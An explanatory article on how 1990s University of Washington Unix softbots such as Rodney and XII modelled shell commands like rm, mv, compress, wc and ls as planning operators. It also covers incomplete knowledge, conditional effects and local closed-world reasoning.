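# Unix Shell Commands as Planning Operators, and Where the Models Departed from Real Behavior

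## Unix softbots and the idea of a planning operator

A softbot, short for "software robot", is a program that acts in a software environment by issuing commands and reading their output. Researchers at the University of Washington built softbots for the Unix operating system in the early 1990s. Unix users do much of their work by typing short commands to a program called the shell. For example, `ls` lists the files in a directory, `rm` deletes a file, `mv` moves or renames a file, and `compress` makes a file smaller. A softbot user stated a goal instead, and the softbot assembled a sequence of commands to reach it, ran them, and tried another approach when a command failed.

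To plan with Unix commands, a softbot needed a description of each command it might use, in a form that a planning algorithm could manipulate. This description, called an operator, states what must be true before the command runs and what the command changes or reveals. Real commands often do more than a short formal description records, so a plan can be correct according to the operators and still go wrong on the machine.

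### Why the researchers chose Unix

In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a preliminary report first circulated in November 1992, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe Unix commands in terms borrowed from robotics. Commands that change the environment, such as `mv` and `compress`, are the softbot's effectors, like a robot's arms and wheels. Commands that return information, such as `ls` and `pwd` (which prints the name of the current directory), are its sensors.

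The choice of Unix also reflected a position in a dispute about how to do AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the field should build on mobile robots, because only a complete agent in a real environment exposes the real problems. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, agreed that research needs complete agents in real environments but denied that these had to be physical. An operating system is a real environment because people depend on it and nobody simplified it for a planner. Experiments on it cost little, and other groups can repeat them. Researchers can also avoid problems that Etzioni and colleagues regard as peripheral, such as noisy sensors and the representation of liquids and shapes.

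That argument is strong for sensing, since `ls` returns exact file names while a camera returns a noisy image. It is weaker for the effects of actions, because what a Unix command does depends on permissions, options, other users and the state of the disk, and its output, though exact, may not mention any of them.

Planning researchers had already worked with Unix. *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, 1988) described a program that answered beginners' questions about Unix in ordinary English. Its planner worked out how to do what the user had asked about, but the program passed the result on as advice. If a user asked it to show who was on the system, it explained how to find out. If a user asked how to crash the system, its goal of protecting the system overrode its goal of helping. Wilensky and colleagues called the task "fail-soft", since a help facility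 can be useful without handling every request. A softbot has less of that protection because it runs commands itself. If its model of `rm` is wrong, the file may already be gone, whereas a user who gets bad advice from a consultant may notice the mistake before typing anything.

A shell script runs a sequence of commands that a programmer has fixed in advance. Etzioni and colleagues set softbots apart by a list of capabilities that includes pursuing explicit goals, composing known actions into new sequences, recovering from errors, learning, and running continuously. They conceded that their own softbots had only a small subset of the capabilities on the list.

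### Rodney

Their general-purpose Unix softbot, Rodney, had four parts. The goal manager received tasks from the user and called the planner when there was something to do. The planner looked for commands that would achieve a goal. The model manager stored the operators and Rodney's facts about its environment. The executor sent commands to the shell and interpreted the text that came back. One task listed in the report is to compress, at midnight, all files larger than 10 megabytes that nobody has modified for more than a week. The report does not trace this task step by step, but the division of labor implies roughly the following sequence. The goal manager holds the request until midnight. Rodney then finds the matching files, and the goal manager gives the planner the goal "this file is compressed" once for each of them. For each file, the planner selects the `compress` operator and checks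 its preconditions, the executor runs the command, and the model manager records the file as compressed.

Rodney could also carry out longer-running tasks, such as monitoring an electronic bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle" or keeping every file in a shared directory readable by a group of co-authors. For these tasks, the goal manager kept a list of events and periodically had the planner check whether any had occurred.

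The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks an unmet condition, finds an operator whose effect achieves it, and adds that operator to the plan. The operator's preconditions then become further conditions to achieve. If one step would undo a condition that another relies on, the planner has to resolve the conflict, for instance by reordering the steps. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives an example from a later softbot. To find a person's e-mail address, it could use a directory service, `netfind`, whose operator requires the person's city or institution. If the softbot had neither, it first searched bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person, which would show where they worked.

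Etzioni and colleagues adapted this procedure from an existing planner, SNLP. Their one large change was to let Rodney run a step before the plan was complete. They had considered two alternatives. One was to prepare a branch for every contingency, which is hard when nobody can list the contingencies beforehand. Their example is a person who logs in to an unfamiliar machine and tries to write out in advance the `cd` and `ls` commands that will map its directories. The other was to assume the missing facts and replan if they proved false. That seemed reasonable for file permissions but absurd for a request to locate a file, where the missing fact is the answer. So Rodney alternated between planning and acting. SNLP has been proved to produce correct plans and to find a plan if one exists, but Etzioni and colleagues acknowledge that adding execution "plays havoc" with both properties.

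If a command succeeded, Rodney updated its stored facts with the effects listed in the operator. This update missed any change that the operator did not list, so the planner could not detect a conflict that such a change would cause. According to the report, a failed command indicated a mistake in either the operator or the stored facts. Rodney did not try to find out which, and instead backtracked and tried something else.

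Describing commands remained a large part of the work as the project grew. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) breaks down the code of the later Internet Softbot as about 10 percent task manager, 25 percent planner, 25 percent model manager, 30 percent domain models, and the rest support code. Operators were the most important part of the domain models. According to the same article, the program was designed to run continuously but rarely lasted more than a few days without a restart.

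### A simple operator for rm

A planner of this kind represents a situation as a set of facts. Each fact applies a predicate, the name of a property or relation, to particular objects. For example, `in(paper.tex, thesis)` means that the file `paper.tex` is in the directory `thesis`. The operator below is a reconstruction for illustration and does not come from Rodney's library. It is far simpler than a working softbot would need. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and ¬ means "not".

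```
rm(?f, ?d)
  preconditions:  isa(?f, file)
                  in(?f, ?d)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  writable(?d)
  effects:        ¬isa(?f, file)
                  ¬in(?f, ?d)
```

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the command `rm paper.tex` the effect ¬`isa(paper.tex, file)`, which corresponds to one of the two effects. The last precondition concerns permission on the directory rather than the file because Unix deletes a file by removing its entry from the directory.

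Suppose `thesis` holds three files and the softbot must delete `figure.ps`. The planner substitutes `figure.ps` for `?f` and `thesis` for `?d`, finds all four preconditions among the facts, and applies the effects.

| Fact | Before | After `rm figure.ps` |
|---|---|---|
| `isa(paper.tex, file)` | true | true |
| `isa(refs.bib, file)` | true | true |
| `isa(figure.ps, file)` | true | removed |
| `in(paper.tex, thesis)` | true | true |
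| `in(refs.bib, thesis)` | true | true |
| `in(figure.ps, thesis)` | true | removed |
| `current-directory(softbot, thesis)` | true | true |
| `writable(thesis)` | true | true |

If S is the set of facts before the command, D the facts that the operator deletes and A the facts that it adds, the new set is (S − D) ∪ A. Here S has eight members, D has two and A is empty, so the new set has six. If the softbot had started in another directory, the third precondition would not have held, and the planner would have added a `cd` command before this one.

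The operator does not mention `paper.tex` or `refs.bib`, so the planner infers that both files still exist. It relies on the STRIPS assumption that whatever an operator does not list as changed stays the same. The assumption is named after STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the early 1970s to control a mobile robot. Without such a rule, whoever wrote the `rm` operator would need an endless list of things that deleting a file does not change, such as the other files, the printer queue and who is logged in. Under the rule, leaving an effect out of an operator amounts to asserting that the effect does not occur.

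An omission in an operator can make the softbot miss a useful plan as well as lead it to a harmful one. Weld and Etzioni discuss a softbot told to bring disk use below 90 percent. The `rm` operator above lists no effect on disk use, so a planner using it would never delete a file for that purpose, although most people would try that first.

### Effects that follow from other effects

Some facts depend on others. A directory is empty when it contains no files, and `rmdir`, the command that deletes a directory, works only on an empty one. Suppose the model gives `rmdir` the precondition `empty(?d)`. The softbot now runs `rm` on all three files in turn. This removes six of the eight facts, leaving the two about the current directory and its permissions. The directory is now empty, but no operator has added `empty(thesis)`. Classical planners make the closed-world assumption, which treats any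 fact missing from the model as false, so the planner treats the directory as not empty and rules out `rmdir`.

This is a small case of the ramification problem, which is how a planner should account for the indirect consequences of an action. One remedy is to give the planner general laws, in this case that a directory is empty exactly when it contains no files, and let it derive the consequences after every step. Weld and Etzioni rule out such laws to keep reasoning about actions simple, and they require each operator to list its changes to every predicate it affects. Their example uses a stack of toy blocks. When someone lifts block A off block B and puts it elsewhere, the fact `on(A, B)` stops being true. Nothing is on top of B any more, which is all that "clear" means, yet the operator still has to list `clear(B)` as a separate effect. They call this "unpalatable" and note that it is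 standard practice.

The fix for `rm` is more complicated than the one for blocks, because deleting a file empties the directory only if it was the last file there. The operator needs a conditional effect, which occurs only if a stated condition holds when the command runs. Here, the effect adds `empty(?d)` if no other file is in `?d`. Weld and Etzioni adopt a richer language that can express this, unlike plain STRIPS.

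Whoever writes the operators must therefore make them complete, and this gets harder as the vocabulary grows. Adding `empty` to the model affects more than `rm`. Moving a file out of a directory may empty it, and moving or copying a file into an empty directory makes it non-empty, so the author has to correct every existing operator that can change the new predicate. The planner cannot detect an operator that the author misses, because under the STRIPS assumption an incomplete operator looks the same as a complete operator for a command with fewer effects.

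### The classical assumptions and Unix

Even a complete list of effects supports correct predictions only under further conditions. Unix violates all of the standard ones, which Weld and Etzioni state. Five years later, Weld (1999), in *Recent Advances in AI Planning*, still defined the classical planning problem by much the same set.

- **The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state.** Nobody can hold the names of all the files on all the machines that the Internet connects, and the facts that a softbot does hold go out of date as people rename files, delete directories and log out.
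- **The agent is the sole cause of change.** Many people and programs use the same Unix machine at once, and any of them with the right permissions can alter a file that the softbot's plan depends on.
- **Actions are atomic, which means that nothing can happen partway through one.** `compress` takes time to work through a large file, and another program can write to that file before it finishes.
- **Effects are deterministic and completely predictable.** The same command can succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon because a disk has filled up or a network gateway is down.

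Most Unix commands behave quite predictably given the full state of the machine and its network. But the softbot's model holds only a tiny part of that state, so the same command can produce different results in two situations that look identical in the model.

The Washington group worked mostly on the problem of incomplete knowledge. In Rodney's language, a fact could be true, false or unknown, and operators could have observational effects, which supply information without changing the world. Etzioni and Weld explain the need for these with a request to send memos to "Mitchell at CMU". A softbot with a record of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University cannot use the closed-world assumption to conclude that there is only one, so it has to check. Rodney had only its periodic checks to detect changes made by other people, and it responded to failed commands by backtracking. Weld and Etzioni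 also proposed a scheme for keeping softbots from doing harm, which compares an operator's listed effects with conditions that the user wants to protect. The scheme relied on all the classical assumptions, and the paper discussed relaxing them only at the end.

Etzioni and Weld write that modern planning algorithms are sound, meaning that any plan they produce will achieve its goal, "modulo certain explicit assumptions". Any proof of soundness assumes, among other things, that the operators are accurate.

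By the time of the preliminary report, Etzioni and colleagues had encoded more than forty Unix commands as operators and were working on many more. People evidently wrote these models by hand, since the report lists learning them from experiments as future work. The report prints only one model, for `wc`, which counts the characters, words and lines in a file. Later papers print a few others, including the one for `netfind`. Because the group's papers do not reproduce the whole library, the printed operators are good evidence of how the softbot modeled those particular commands but only weak evidence of how it modeled the rest. The unpublished operators may have recorded effects that the published examples leave out.

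## Operators for commands that change files

The operator that Etzioni and colleagues published for `wc` has six preconditions, none of them specific to counting words. The file must exist, have a certain name and be in a certain directory; that directory must exist; and the softbot must have permission to read the file and be in the same directory. An operator for a command that changes files needs much the same preconditions and must also list the changes. The operators below for `cd`, `chmod`, `rm`, `mv` and `compress` are reconstructions that follow the `wc` pattern. Two of their lines match published ones: the effect of `rm` that the file no longer exists, and the effect of `compress` on a file's length.

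### Files and their names

The simple `rm` operator above treated `paper.tex` as the file itself, whereas the Washington operators distinguished a file from its name. In the `wc` operator, `?file` stands for a file and `?name` for the text that a user would type, and a separate fact connects the two. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) includes an `ls` operator for a later planner, XII. This operator records a file's directory, name and full path as three different facts.

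Treating a file's name as a property of the file, separate from the file itself, makes renaming simple to model. The operator for `mv paper.tex draft.tex` replaces one fact, and the STRIPS assumption preserves the others. If a file were the same thing as its name, the command would destroy one object and create another. The operator would have to copy every fact about the old object to the new one, including its length, its owner and who may read it, and the softbot would lose any fact that whoever wrote the operator forgot to include.

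A name alone is also a poor identifier, because files in different directories can share it. The University of Victoria's *Basic UNIX Commands* explains that two files in the same directory cannot have the same name, so a directory and a name such as `paper.tex` together identify a file.

Treating the name as a changeable property also creates a danger. Etzioni and colleagues imagine a softbot with the goal of finding a file named `core-dump`. A planner that may reach the goal by any means could rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. Unix writes a core dump when a program crashes, and users often delete it. If the next step is to delete the file with that name, the user loses the paper.

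*An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) defined UWL, the language in which Rodney's operators were written. UWL deals with the core-dump problem by marking each goal and precondition. The planner may achieve a condition marked `satisfy` by any means. If a condition is marked `find-out`, then, roughly, the softbot must learn that the condition is true without changing it.

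The `wc` operator requires the file to be in the softbot's current directory. It marks the file's directory `find-out` and the softbot's `satisfy`, so a planner can meet this requirement only by moving the softbot to the file, not by moving the file to the softbot.

### `cd` and `chmod` in plain STRIPS

Plain STRIPS, which can only add and delete facts, is enough for `cd`, the command that changes the current directory.

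```
cd(?old, ?new)
  preconditions:  isa(?new, directory)
                  searchable(?new)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?old)
  effects:        current-directory(softbot, ?new)
                  ¬current-directory(softbot, ?old)
```

The first precondition rules out `cd paper.tex`, and the second covers the permission that Unix requires for entering a directory. The third gives `?old` a value. A user can type `cd` from anywhere, but a STRIPS operator can delete only facts that it names, so it has to name the directory that the softbot is leaving. Without the deletion, the model would place the softbot in two directories at once. If `?old` and `?new` are the same directory, the result is still correct, because the planner removes the deleted facts before it adds the new ones.

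With no argument, `cd` takes the user to their home directory. The operator can cover that case if the model records which directory is home, although the text sent to the shell would omit the directory.

The command `chmod` changes who may use a file. For example, `chmod g+r` lets members of the file's group, such as the co-authors of a paper, read it.

```
chmod-g+r(?f, ?n, ?d)
  preconditions:  isa(?f, file)
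                  name(?f, ?n)
                  in(?f, ?d)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  owner(?f, softbot)
  effects:        group-readable(?f)
```

The `isa` line establishes that there is a file to change, and the `name` line supplies the text for the shell. The next two lines together require the softbot to be in the directory that holds the file, because the shell looks for a bare file name in the current directory. If the softbot typed full paths, the operator could drop the requirement about the current directory but would need a fact giving the path. The `owner` line is needed because Unix lets only a file's owner or the system administrator change its permissions, so permission to write to the file is not enough. The single effect does not change the file's name, location or contents.

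Now suppose the goal is to make every file in a directory group-readable. With this operator the planner needs one step for each file, and it needs to know what the files are. ADL, the Action Description Language that Edwin Pednault developed in the 1980s, allows an effect to cover every object that meets a description:

```
chmod-g+r-all(?d)
  preconditions:  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
  effects:        for every ?f, when isa(?f, file), in(?f, ?d)
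                  and owner(?f, softbot):
                      group-readable(?f)
```

This corresponds to `chmod g+r *`, in which the shell replaces the asterisk with a list of file names. Golden and colleagues use this command to show that XII could match the whole effect to the whole goal, and so run one command without knowing which files, if any, were in the directory. In the reconstruction, XII would still need to know that the softbot owned all the files.

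With this shortcut, the planner must also check for files added to the directory later. If another step moves a file in after the `chmod` but before the goal must hold, that file may not be group-readable. The goal that every file be group-readable would then fail, even though no step had changed the permissions of the files already there. XII could reorder the steps, or it could add a goal that the new file be either group-readable or outside the directory.

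### `rm` and the last file in a directory

With names separated from files, the operator for `rm` becomes:

```
rm(?f, ?n, ?d)
  preconditions:  isa(?f, file)
                  name(?f, ?n)
                  in(?f, ?d)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  writable(?d)
  effects:        ¬isa(?f, file)
                  ¬name(?f, ?n)
                  ¬in(?f, ?d)
                  when no other file is in ?d:
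                      empty(?d)
```

The first four preconditions serve the same purposes as in `chmod`. The lines `writable(?d)`, `¬isa` and `¬in` come from the simpler operator, and the conditional effect keeps `empty` up to date. The new effect, `¬name`, frees the file's name for another file.

The operator leaves any facts about the file's length, owner and permissions in the model. An author could delete them too, with a quantified effect for each property, or could keep them and rely on other operators to check `isa` first. The second choice is simpler but works only if everyone who later adds an operator remembers the check.

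This notation does not mark `rm` as irreversible. The planner represents both `rm` and `cd` as changes to some facts. Irreversibility matters to a softbot that acts before its plan is complete, because backtracking cannot bring a deleted file back. Golden and colleagues point out that such a command can make a solvable goal unsolvable. They add that this makes it hard even to define what it would mean for their planner to find a plan whenever one exists.

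### `mv` and conditional effects

The effect of `mv paper.tex old` depends on what `old` is. If `old` doesn't exist, the command renames the file to `old`. If `old` is a directory, the command moves the file into it and keeps the file's name. SWI-Prolog's *shell.pl*, which imitates simple shell commands in Prolog, describes its own `mv` the same way. If `old` is an existing file, the Unix command normally replaces it, and its earlier contents are lost.

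An ADL operator can represent all three outcomes. The operator below moves a single file and, for brevity, requires `?t` to be a name in the current directory.

```
mv(?f, ?n, ?d, ?t)
  preconditions:  isa(?f, file)
                  name(?f, ?n)
                  in(?f, ?d)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  writable(?d)
                  ?t ≠ ?n
  effects:
    when no directory in ?d has the name ?t:
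                  name(?f, ?t)
                  ¬name(?f, ?n)
    for every ?x, when isa(?x, file), in(?x, ?d) and name(?x, ?t):
                  ¬isa(?x, file)
                  ¬in(?x, ?d)
                  ¬name(?x, ?t)
    for every ?x, when isa(?x, directory), in(?x, ?d),
    name(?x, ?t) and writable(?x):
                  in(?f, ?x)
                  ¬in(?f, ?d)
```

The preconditions repeat those of `rm`, since moving a file also removes an entry from its directory. The last line excludes moving a file onto itself. The renaming effect applies whether `?t` is unused or belongs to a file. The overwriting effect removes the file that was named `?t`. The last effect moves `?f` into a directory and requires permission to write there. If the softbot lacks that permission, none of the three effects applies, so the operator predicts no change. This is correct, since the real command fails.

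Suppose `f1` is the file with the name `paper.tex` in the directory `thesis`. The same command then has these results:

| `old` before the command | `f1` afterwards | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| does not exist | in `thesis`, with the name `old` | none |
| a file, `f2` | in `thesis`, with the name `old` | `f2` no longer exists |
| a writable directory | in `old`, with the name `paper.tex` | none |

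All the conditions refer to the situation before the command runs. If they referred to the situation after it, `f1` would be a file in `thesis` with the name `old`, and the operator would delete the file it had just renamed.

The operator is still incomplete. If `old` is a directory that already contains a `paper.tex`, the real command normally replaces that file, and the operator would need a fourth effect to predict this.

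Plain STRIPS requires a separate operator for each outcome, with the type of the target in its preconditions. Because plain STRIPS accepts only positive preconditions, "nothing has this name" must be represented by a separate fact, such as `unused(?d, ?t)`, and every operator that creates, renames or deletes a file must keep that fact up to date. A command whose result depends on k independent yes-or-no conditions can need 2^k STRIPS operators, one for each combination (32 for five conditions), while k conditional effects may be enough in ADL.

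The two approaches also differ in what the planner must know before it acts. Golden's *Leap Before You Look*, which describes XII's successor PUCCINI, distinguishes the primary preconditions of a command from the secondary preconditions of its conditional effects. The planner must always establish the primary ones, but a secondary precondition matters only if the plan depends on that effect. The softbot can therefore run `mv` with the ADL operator without knowing what `old` is, whereas it would have to find out before using any of the three STRIPS operators.

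That freedom is convenient but risky. If the only goal is for `f1` to have the name `old`, the command succeeds whether or not it destroys `f2`, so the planner does not check. It does check if a later step needs `f2`. A planner of this family records such a dependence as a causal link, which means that one step, or the initial state, supplies a fact that a later step uses. The overwriting effect threatens the link. The planner can move the `mv` outside the period that the link covers. Because the effect is conditional, it can also use confrontation, which adds the goal of making the condition false. Here it could first rename `f2` to `old.bak`, so that the `mv` no longer destroys it.

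### `compress` and incomplete knowledge

According to the Plan 9 manual's *COMPRESS(1)*, the command replaces a file with a smaller one whose name ends in `.Z`, and preserves its owner, its permissions and its access and modification times. Plan 9 was a Bell Labs operating system that followed Unix, and its manual page still includes remarks about Unix versions of the program. An operator for `compress` can use UWL's marks, together with its label `cause` for an effect that changes the world:

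```
compress(?f, ?n, ?d)
  preconditions:  find-out  isa(?f, file)
                  find-out  name(?f, ?n)
                  find-out  in(?f, ?d)
                  satisfy   current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  satisfy   readable(?f)
                  satisfy   writable(?d)
                  satisfy   ¬compressed(?f)
  effects:        cause     compressed(?f)
                  cause     name(?f, ?n.Z)
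                  cause     ¬name(?f, ?n)
                  cause     length(?f, ?l) becomes unknown
```

The three `find-out` lines identify the file and keep the planner from renaming or moving something to fit the description. The softbot must be able to read the file to compress it, and must be able to write to the directory because the command creates one entry there and removes another. The last precondition stops the softbot from compressing a file twice.

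In the effects, `?n.Z` stands for the old name with `.Z` added to the end. Separating files from names also lets the model keep the same object `?f` throughout, although the real command writes a new file and deletes the old one. The compressed version keeps the original's owner and permissions, as the manual describes, and the STRIPS assumption means the operator needs no line for this.

The line about length needs UWL's third truth value, unknown. Before the command runs, the softbot's model may list the file's length as 120,000 characters. Compression changes that length, but the softbot can't predict the new value. A plain STRIPS operator could either keep the old figure, which would be wrong, or delete it, which would make every possible length false under the closed-world assumption. Golden and colleagues give `compress` an effect that sets the length to unknown, so a softbot that needs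 the new figure has to look it up.

The Plan 9 manual lists several cases in which `compress` leaves a file unchanged, and each could be another precondition. The program skips directories and other special files. On Unix it also skips files that have additional names, and some versions skip files whose names are longer than 12 characters. It also skips files whose names already end in `.Z`. This condition is close to `¬compressed(?f)` but not identical, because the program goes by the name. If an uncompressed file is named `notes.Z`, the operator predicts that `compress` will work, but the program will not compress it.

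SADL, the language of PUCCINI's operators, combined UWL's marks with ADL's conditional and quantified effects. Golden illustrates the combination with a softbot whose goal is to compress `aips.tex` and which could run `compress /papers/*`, a command that compresses every file in `/papers`. The command achieves the goal only if `aips.tex` is in that directory, so the file's presence there is a secondary precondition. The softbot can list the directory to check for the file, or it can move the file there. Either way, the command would also compress every other file in `/papers`, which the stated goal does not rule out.

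*Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) introduced a further mark, `initially`, which refers to the time when the softbot received its goal. With it, a user can ask the softbot to rename the file currently named `paper.tex` to `kr.tex`. UWL's `find-out` is too strict for that request because it forbids changing the name that identifies the file. Combining `initially` with `satisfy` also gives what Golden calls a "tidiness" goal, which lets the softbot change something as long as it restores the original value by the end.

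### Printing a compressed file

Suppose a user wants to print a compressed file and have it compressed again afterwards. The file, `f1`, is in `thesis` under the name `paper.tex.Z`. The softbot starts in the user's home directory and has the necessary permissions.

The plan needs two more operators. `uncompress` reverses `compress`. It requires a compressed file, removes `.Z` from the name and again makes the length unknown. `lpr`, the Unix printing command, has the effect `printed(?f)` and the usual preconditions about the file, its name, its directory and permission to read it. It also has the precondition `¬compressed(?f)`, which reflects the user's goal more than a requirement of the command, since some printing systems would accept the compressed file and print gibberish.

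The planner starts from the goal `printed(f1)` and selects `lpr`, whose preconditions include an uncompressed file, and then `uncompress` to meet that precondition. The tidiness goal requires `f1` to be compressed at the end. The planner may first try to meet this goal with a causal link from the initial state, where `f1` is already compressed. But `uncompress` would break that link wherever it went in the plan, and its effect has no condition that the planner could make false. So the planner drops the link and adds a `compress` step. This step must come after `uncompress`, because it needs an uncompressed file, and after `lpr`, because `lpr` also needs the file uncompressed. All three commands require the softbot to be in `thesis`, so the plan begins with one `cd`.

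| Fact in the model | Start | After `cd thesis` | After `uncompress paper.tex.Z` | After `lpr paper.tex` | After `compress paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current directory | home | `thesis` | `thesis` | `thesis` | `thesis` |
| name of `f1` | `paper.tex.Z` | `paper.tex.Z` | `paper.tex` | `paper.tex` | `paper.tex.Z` |
| `compressed(f1)` | true | true | false | false | true |
| length of `f1` | 41,200 | 41,200 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
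| `printed(f1)` | false | false | false | true | true |

`f1` is the same object in every column, even though its name changes twice, so the planner can match the request to print the compressed file to a command that prints `paper.tex`. Without the tidiness goal, the plan would end after `lpr` and leave the file uncompressed.

The length is still unknown at the end. Compressing the same contents again with the same program and settings should produce a file of the original size, but the planner cannot infer this from the operators. The model contains no false statement about the length, but it is less informative than at the start.

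Rodney would have built this plan less directly. Etzioni and colleagues had simplified its planner so that it could not use a step already in the unfinished plan to achieve a new goal. It could use the current state, so once Rodney had run `cd thesis`, later commands could use the recorded result.

### What each added condition costs

Whoever writes an operator has to decide how many of the real command's conditions to include. Each one makes the prediction more accurate but gives the planner another condition to establish. If a search involves n choices with b options each, the number of combinations can reach b^n. The `compress` operator above has seven preconditions. With two ways to meet each of them, a planner could face 2^7 = 128 combinations. Leaving out the two permissions and the check for an already compressed file would reduce this to 2^4 = 16. Most cases are easier, because a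 fact already in the model can settle a precondition immediately. However, an unknown permission may require another command with its own preconditions.

A more expressive language can reduce search as well as add to it. Golden and colleagues found that matching quantified effects directly to quantified goals gave XII more options at each choice but often led to shorter plans, and so to less search. The new kinds of conflict added only a few ways to resolve a threat, at most three in their Unix operators.

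Leaving out some conditions also does more harm than leaving out others. If the `compress` operator lacks the precondition `readable(?f)`, the softbot may try to compress a file that it cannot read. The command then fails without changing the file, and the planner can try something else, so omitting the precondition may be a reasonable way to save work. If the `mv` operator lacks its overwriting effect, the command can succeed and destroy a file, and the softbot gets no error that would prompt it to check.

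## Operators for commands that gather information

After `compress` runs, the softbot no longer knows the file's length and needs another command to find it. Plain STRIPS cannot describe a command that only gathers information. Its operators list only changes to the world, so `wc` and `ls` would have empty effect lists, and a planner would never select either one to achieve a condition.

### Three truth values and two kinds of effect

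UWL's third truth value, unknown, applies to any statement that the initial state does not mention and no later step has settled. Etzioni and colleagues chose this scheme over richer logics of knowledge and belief because nobody had built a working planner with them. As a result, a softbot can record that a file's location is unknown but not that the file is in one of two particular directories.

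UWL also separates causal effects, marked `cause`, from observational effects, marked `observe`. An observational effect can take either of two forms:

```
observe  protection(paper.tex, readable) = !v
observe  word.count(paper.tex, !word)
```

An observation can supply the truth value of a complete statement, such as whether `paper.tex` is readable, or a missing value within a statement. Names that begin with an exclamation mark are run-time variables, whose values the softbot learns only by running the command. The planner can use such a variable in later steps before its value is known. For example, the `netfind` operator has the observational effect `userid(?person, !userid)`, so the planner can include a later step that sends mail to `!userid`.

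A sensing command can run successfully without helping to achieve the goal. For example, if the goal is to be in the root directory, the planner may choose a command that reports the current directory, to check whether the softbot is already there. If the softbot is elsewhere, the planner backtracks and chooses `cd` instead.

Besides `satisfy` and `find-out`, UWL has a third goal annotation, `hands-off`, which forbids the plan from changing a statement's truth value. Etzioni and colleagues suggest applying it to statements that files exist, to stop Rodney from deleting any.

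### The `wc` operator line by line

This is the published operator, rewritten in the notation of the earlier reconstructions:

```
wc(?f)
  preconditions:  find-out  isa(?f, file)
                  find-out  isa(?d, directory)
                  find-out  name(?f, ?n)
                  find-out  in(?f, ?d)
                  satisfy   readable(?f)
                  satisfy   current-directory(softbot, ?d)
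  effects:        observe   character-count(?f, !char)
                  observe   word-count(?f, !word)
                  observe   line-count(?f, !line)
```

The first four lines identify the file and its directory. They are marked `find-out`, so the planner cannot create a file just to have something to count.

The fifth line is marked `satisfy`, so if the file is unreadable and the softbot owns it, the planner may run `chmod`. A request to count the words in a file could therefore lead the softbot to change the file's permissions, and the operator would not make it restore them. The sixth line lets the planner add a `cd`.

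The three effects match the three numbers that `wc` prints. If the goal is to find a file with more than 5,000 words, the planner selects `wc` because `!word` might exceed 5,000. If the command reports 42 words for `paper.tex`, the softbot records that number and the planner tries another file.

The operator describes `wc` well, with small exceptions. By default, `wc` reports a byte count, which equals the character count only if each character takes one byte. The operator also lists no causal effects, although reading a file can update its access time.

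### Why `ls` needs a quantified effect

`wc` always returns three numbers, so its operator needs three run-time variables. `ls` may return no files or thousands, and the author of the operator cannot know how many variables to provide. Rodney's goal manager dealt with this outside the planner, by sending it a separate goal for each file. XII put the set into the operator itself. Below is its published `ls` operator in the same simplified notation, with `parent.dir` in place of `in`:

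```
ls(?d, ?dp)
  preconditions:  satisfy   current.shell(csh)
                  satisfy   current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  satisfy   readable(?d)
                  find-out  path(?d, ?dp)
  effects:        for every file !f in ?d, there exist
                  a path !p and a name !n such that:
                      observe  parent.dir(!f, ?d)
                      observe  path(!f, !p)
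                      observe  name(!f, !n)
  interface:      send "ls -a"
                  translate the reply with ls-sense
```

The first precondition requires the C shell, one of several Unix shells. The second and third require the softbot to be in the directory and to have permission to read it, and the fourth supplies the directory's full path. The `for every` line covers any number of files. The interface lines specify the text to send to the shell and the wrapper that turns the reply into facts.

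The words "for every" also cover files that the command does not list. If `ls -a` prints `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`, the softbot learns that both are in the directory and that no other file is.

### Local closed-world information

The softbot cannot store this second piece of information as ordinary facts, because it would need one false statement for every possible file that is absent. Golden and colleagues store it as a single formula:

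LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex))

In general, LCW(Φ) means that the softbot's list of facts contains every true statement that can be formed by substituting objects for the variables in Φ. The formula above therefore means that the list includes every file in `/tex`, and LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex) ∧ length(*f*, *l*)) means that it includes every such file together with its length.

XII keeps LCW formulas in a second database beside its facts. To answer a question, it looks first for the fact itself. If the fact is missing, XII checks whether an LCW formula covers the question. If one does, the answer is false, and otherwise it is unknown. After `ls -a` in `/tex`, the lookup gives these results:

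| Question | Stored as a fact? | Covered by LCW? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is `paper.tex` in `/tex`? | yes | not needed | true |
| Is `foo` in `/tex`? | no | yes | false |
| Is `foo` in `/img`? | no | no | unknown |
| Is the length of `paper.tex` 900? | no | no | unknown |

The closed-world assumption would have made the last three answers false. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) presents LCW as a middle position between planners that assume a closed world without reasoning about it and general logics that require a lot of computation.

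The softbot can also combine LCW formulas. If it knows all the files that Smith owns and all the files in `/tex`, then it also knows all of Smith's files in `/tex`, because any such file must appear in both sets of facts. The reverse inference fails because a complete list of Smith's files in `/tex` may leave out other people's files there.

Operators do not have to include these formulas, because XII derives them from quantified effects and from rules that a property has only one value. For example, each file has a single word count, so when `wc` reports 42 words for `paper.tex`, XII also adds LCW(word.count(paper.tex, *c*)), which makes every other count false. A later, simplified `ls` operator in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (Shaked and Weld, 2003) includes the LCW formula as an explicit effect.

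### Updating LCW when files change

Sensing can only add LCW, but a command that changes files can add or destroy it. The table applies Golden and colleagues' rules to a softbot that knows all the files in `/tex` and their lengths.

| Softbot's action | Knows all files in `/tex`? | Knows all their lengths? |
|---|---|---|
| creates a file there, length unknown | yes | no |
| deletes a file there | yes | yes |
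| moves a file in, length unknown | yes | no |
| moves a file in, length known | yes | yes |
| moves a file out | yes | yes |
| compresses a file there | yes | no |

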